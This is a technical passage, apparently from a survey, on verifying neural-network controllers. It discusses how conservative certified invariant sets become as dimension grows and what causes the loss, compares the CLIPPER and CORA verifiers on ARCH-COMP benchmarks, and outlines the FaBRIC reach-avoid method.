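Small losses along each axis compound as the number of dimensions grows. In the running example, the graph method with unit cells certified [−4, 4], which is 8/9 the length of the largest invariant set. For n independent copies of the loop, the same method certifies a cube with (8/9)ⁿ of the volume of the largest invariant set.

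| State variables | Volume left at 8/9 per axis | Volume left at 99% per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 98% |
| 4 | 62% | 96% |
| 6 | 49% | 94% |
| 8 | 39% | 92% |
| 56 | 0.14% | 57% |

A volume ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the dimension n. Its nth root gives the equivalent ratio per axis. The median PVTOL set of Song and colleagues has 0.02 per cent of the preferred volume, or 25 per cent per axis, compared with 79 per cent per axis for cart-pole and 85 per cent for the pendulum. The PVTOL ratio is still much lower, but by a factor of about three per axis instead of several thousand in volume.

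The bounds on the ratio widen in the same way. For eight copies of the running example, the lower bound from the shrinking and growing searches falls from 97.7 per cent to 83 per cent.

### Shape, bounding error and search

The conservatism ratio is the product of three factors:

- the volume of the largest invariant set of the chosen shape, divided by that of the largest invariant set of any shape;
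- the volume of the largest set of that shape that the tool's bounds can certify, divided by that of the largest invariant set of the shape;
- the volume of the set the search actually finds, divided by that of the largest one it could have certified.

For the loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks distances by a fifth, the largest invariant set inside the square [−1, 1]² is an octagon. The largest disc inside the octagon covers 81 per cent of its area. The other 19 per cent is lost because of the disc's shape, so better bounds or a longer search cannot recover it.

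In the running example an interval is the right shape, so the first factor is 1. If the tool's bounds are too high by 0.02, the largest interval it can certify is [−4.4, 4.4], and the bounding factor is 97.8 per cent. The search that shrinks [−5, 5] by a factor of 0.9 after every failure stops at [−4.05, 4.05], so the search factor is 92 per cent and the product of the three factors is 90 per cent. Smaller search steps would help, but reducing the bounding error to 0.001 would not, because the search would still reject 4.5 and go straight to 4.05.

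The experiments of Ledesma Martin and Pauli show how much area can be lost because of the shape of the quadratic form V alone. The five pendulum runs differed only in the controller, and the first certified area was 60.451 in each. Once the verifier had proved that V decreases throughout the square, this area was that of the largest ellipse of V's shape that fits inside the square, so tighter bounds on the network could not have increased it. The ellipse fills 10.5 per cent of the square, whereas a disc would fill 79 per cent.

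### What the competition benchmarks ask for

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. One category covers plants with neural network controllers. Results for this category appear in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) and, most recently, the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

None of the 2025 benchmark problems requires a proof of safety for unlimited time, judging by the list in *Closing the Loop*, a comparison by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026). The list contains 12 problems from nine systems, and each problem has a fixed horizon of 10 to 50 steps. Every trajectory must reach a goal region within the horizon while avoiding forbidden states.

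The comparison introduces CLIPPER, a verifier that chains copies of the plant and network into one computation graph for the whole horizon, so its affine bounds can relate a late state to the initial one. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the input range of a neuron or the range of a state variable at the initial or an intermediate step. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, splitting both initial and intermediate states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial states.

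The table compares CLIPPER with CORA, the next most successful of the six tools in the test. Times are in seconds. An asterisk marks problems whose specification does not hold. For these, the time is how long it took to compute the reachable sets.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 (a cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
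| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | no result |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |

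CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, or the docking problem, which has four, so even systems this small can still be too hard to verify over 50 steps. Harapanahalli and Coogan certified a platoon with 56 state variables for unlimited time, but they trained its controller so that the proof would work.

CLIPPER reports its reachable sets as boxes, which grow when the true set rotates. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA, which uses zonotopes, was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems.

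Some of the tools are closely related to those that certify invariant sets. Another entrant, immrax, comes from Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan and uses inclusion functions, the same kind of bounds as their invariance test. It produced results on seven of the 12 problems.

A fixed horizon makes sense for docking, which has a natural end, but less so for cruise control, where the car must keep its distance for as long as it drives. The cruise control benchmark sets the horizon at 50 steps. In Bacci and colleagues' own version of the task, successful proofs took 467 steps on average before the containment test passed.

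FaBRIC, the method introduced in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, also has a fixed horizon. Akinwande and colleagues say that certificates such as Lyapunov functions give formal guarantees but are often hard to compute in practice. They instead combine a forward analysis from the initial states with a backward analysis from the goal. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, an earlier outline by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), explains how the two analyses are combined. The tool divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps. It over-approximates the states the loop can be in after F steps, and under-approximates the states that are certain to reach the goal in B more. If the first set lies inside the second, every trajectory reaches the goal.

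To find a backward set, one version of the method starts with a box containing every state that could reach the target in one step. It then shrinks the box around its centre to find the largest size at which every next state lands in the target. This resembles the search that finds invariant sets by growing them. If a one-step check shows that the goal region is invariant, the union of the goal and these backward boxes is invariant too, because one step takes each box into the one before it. If the union contains no forbidden state, the same computation would then give a guarantee for unlimited time.
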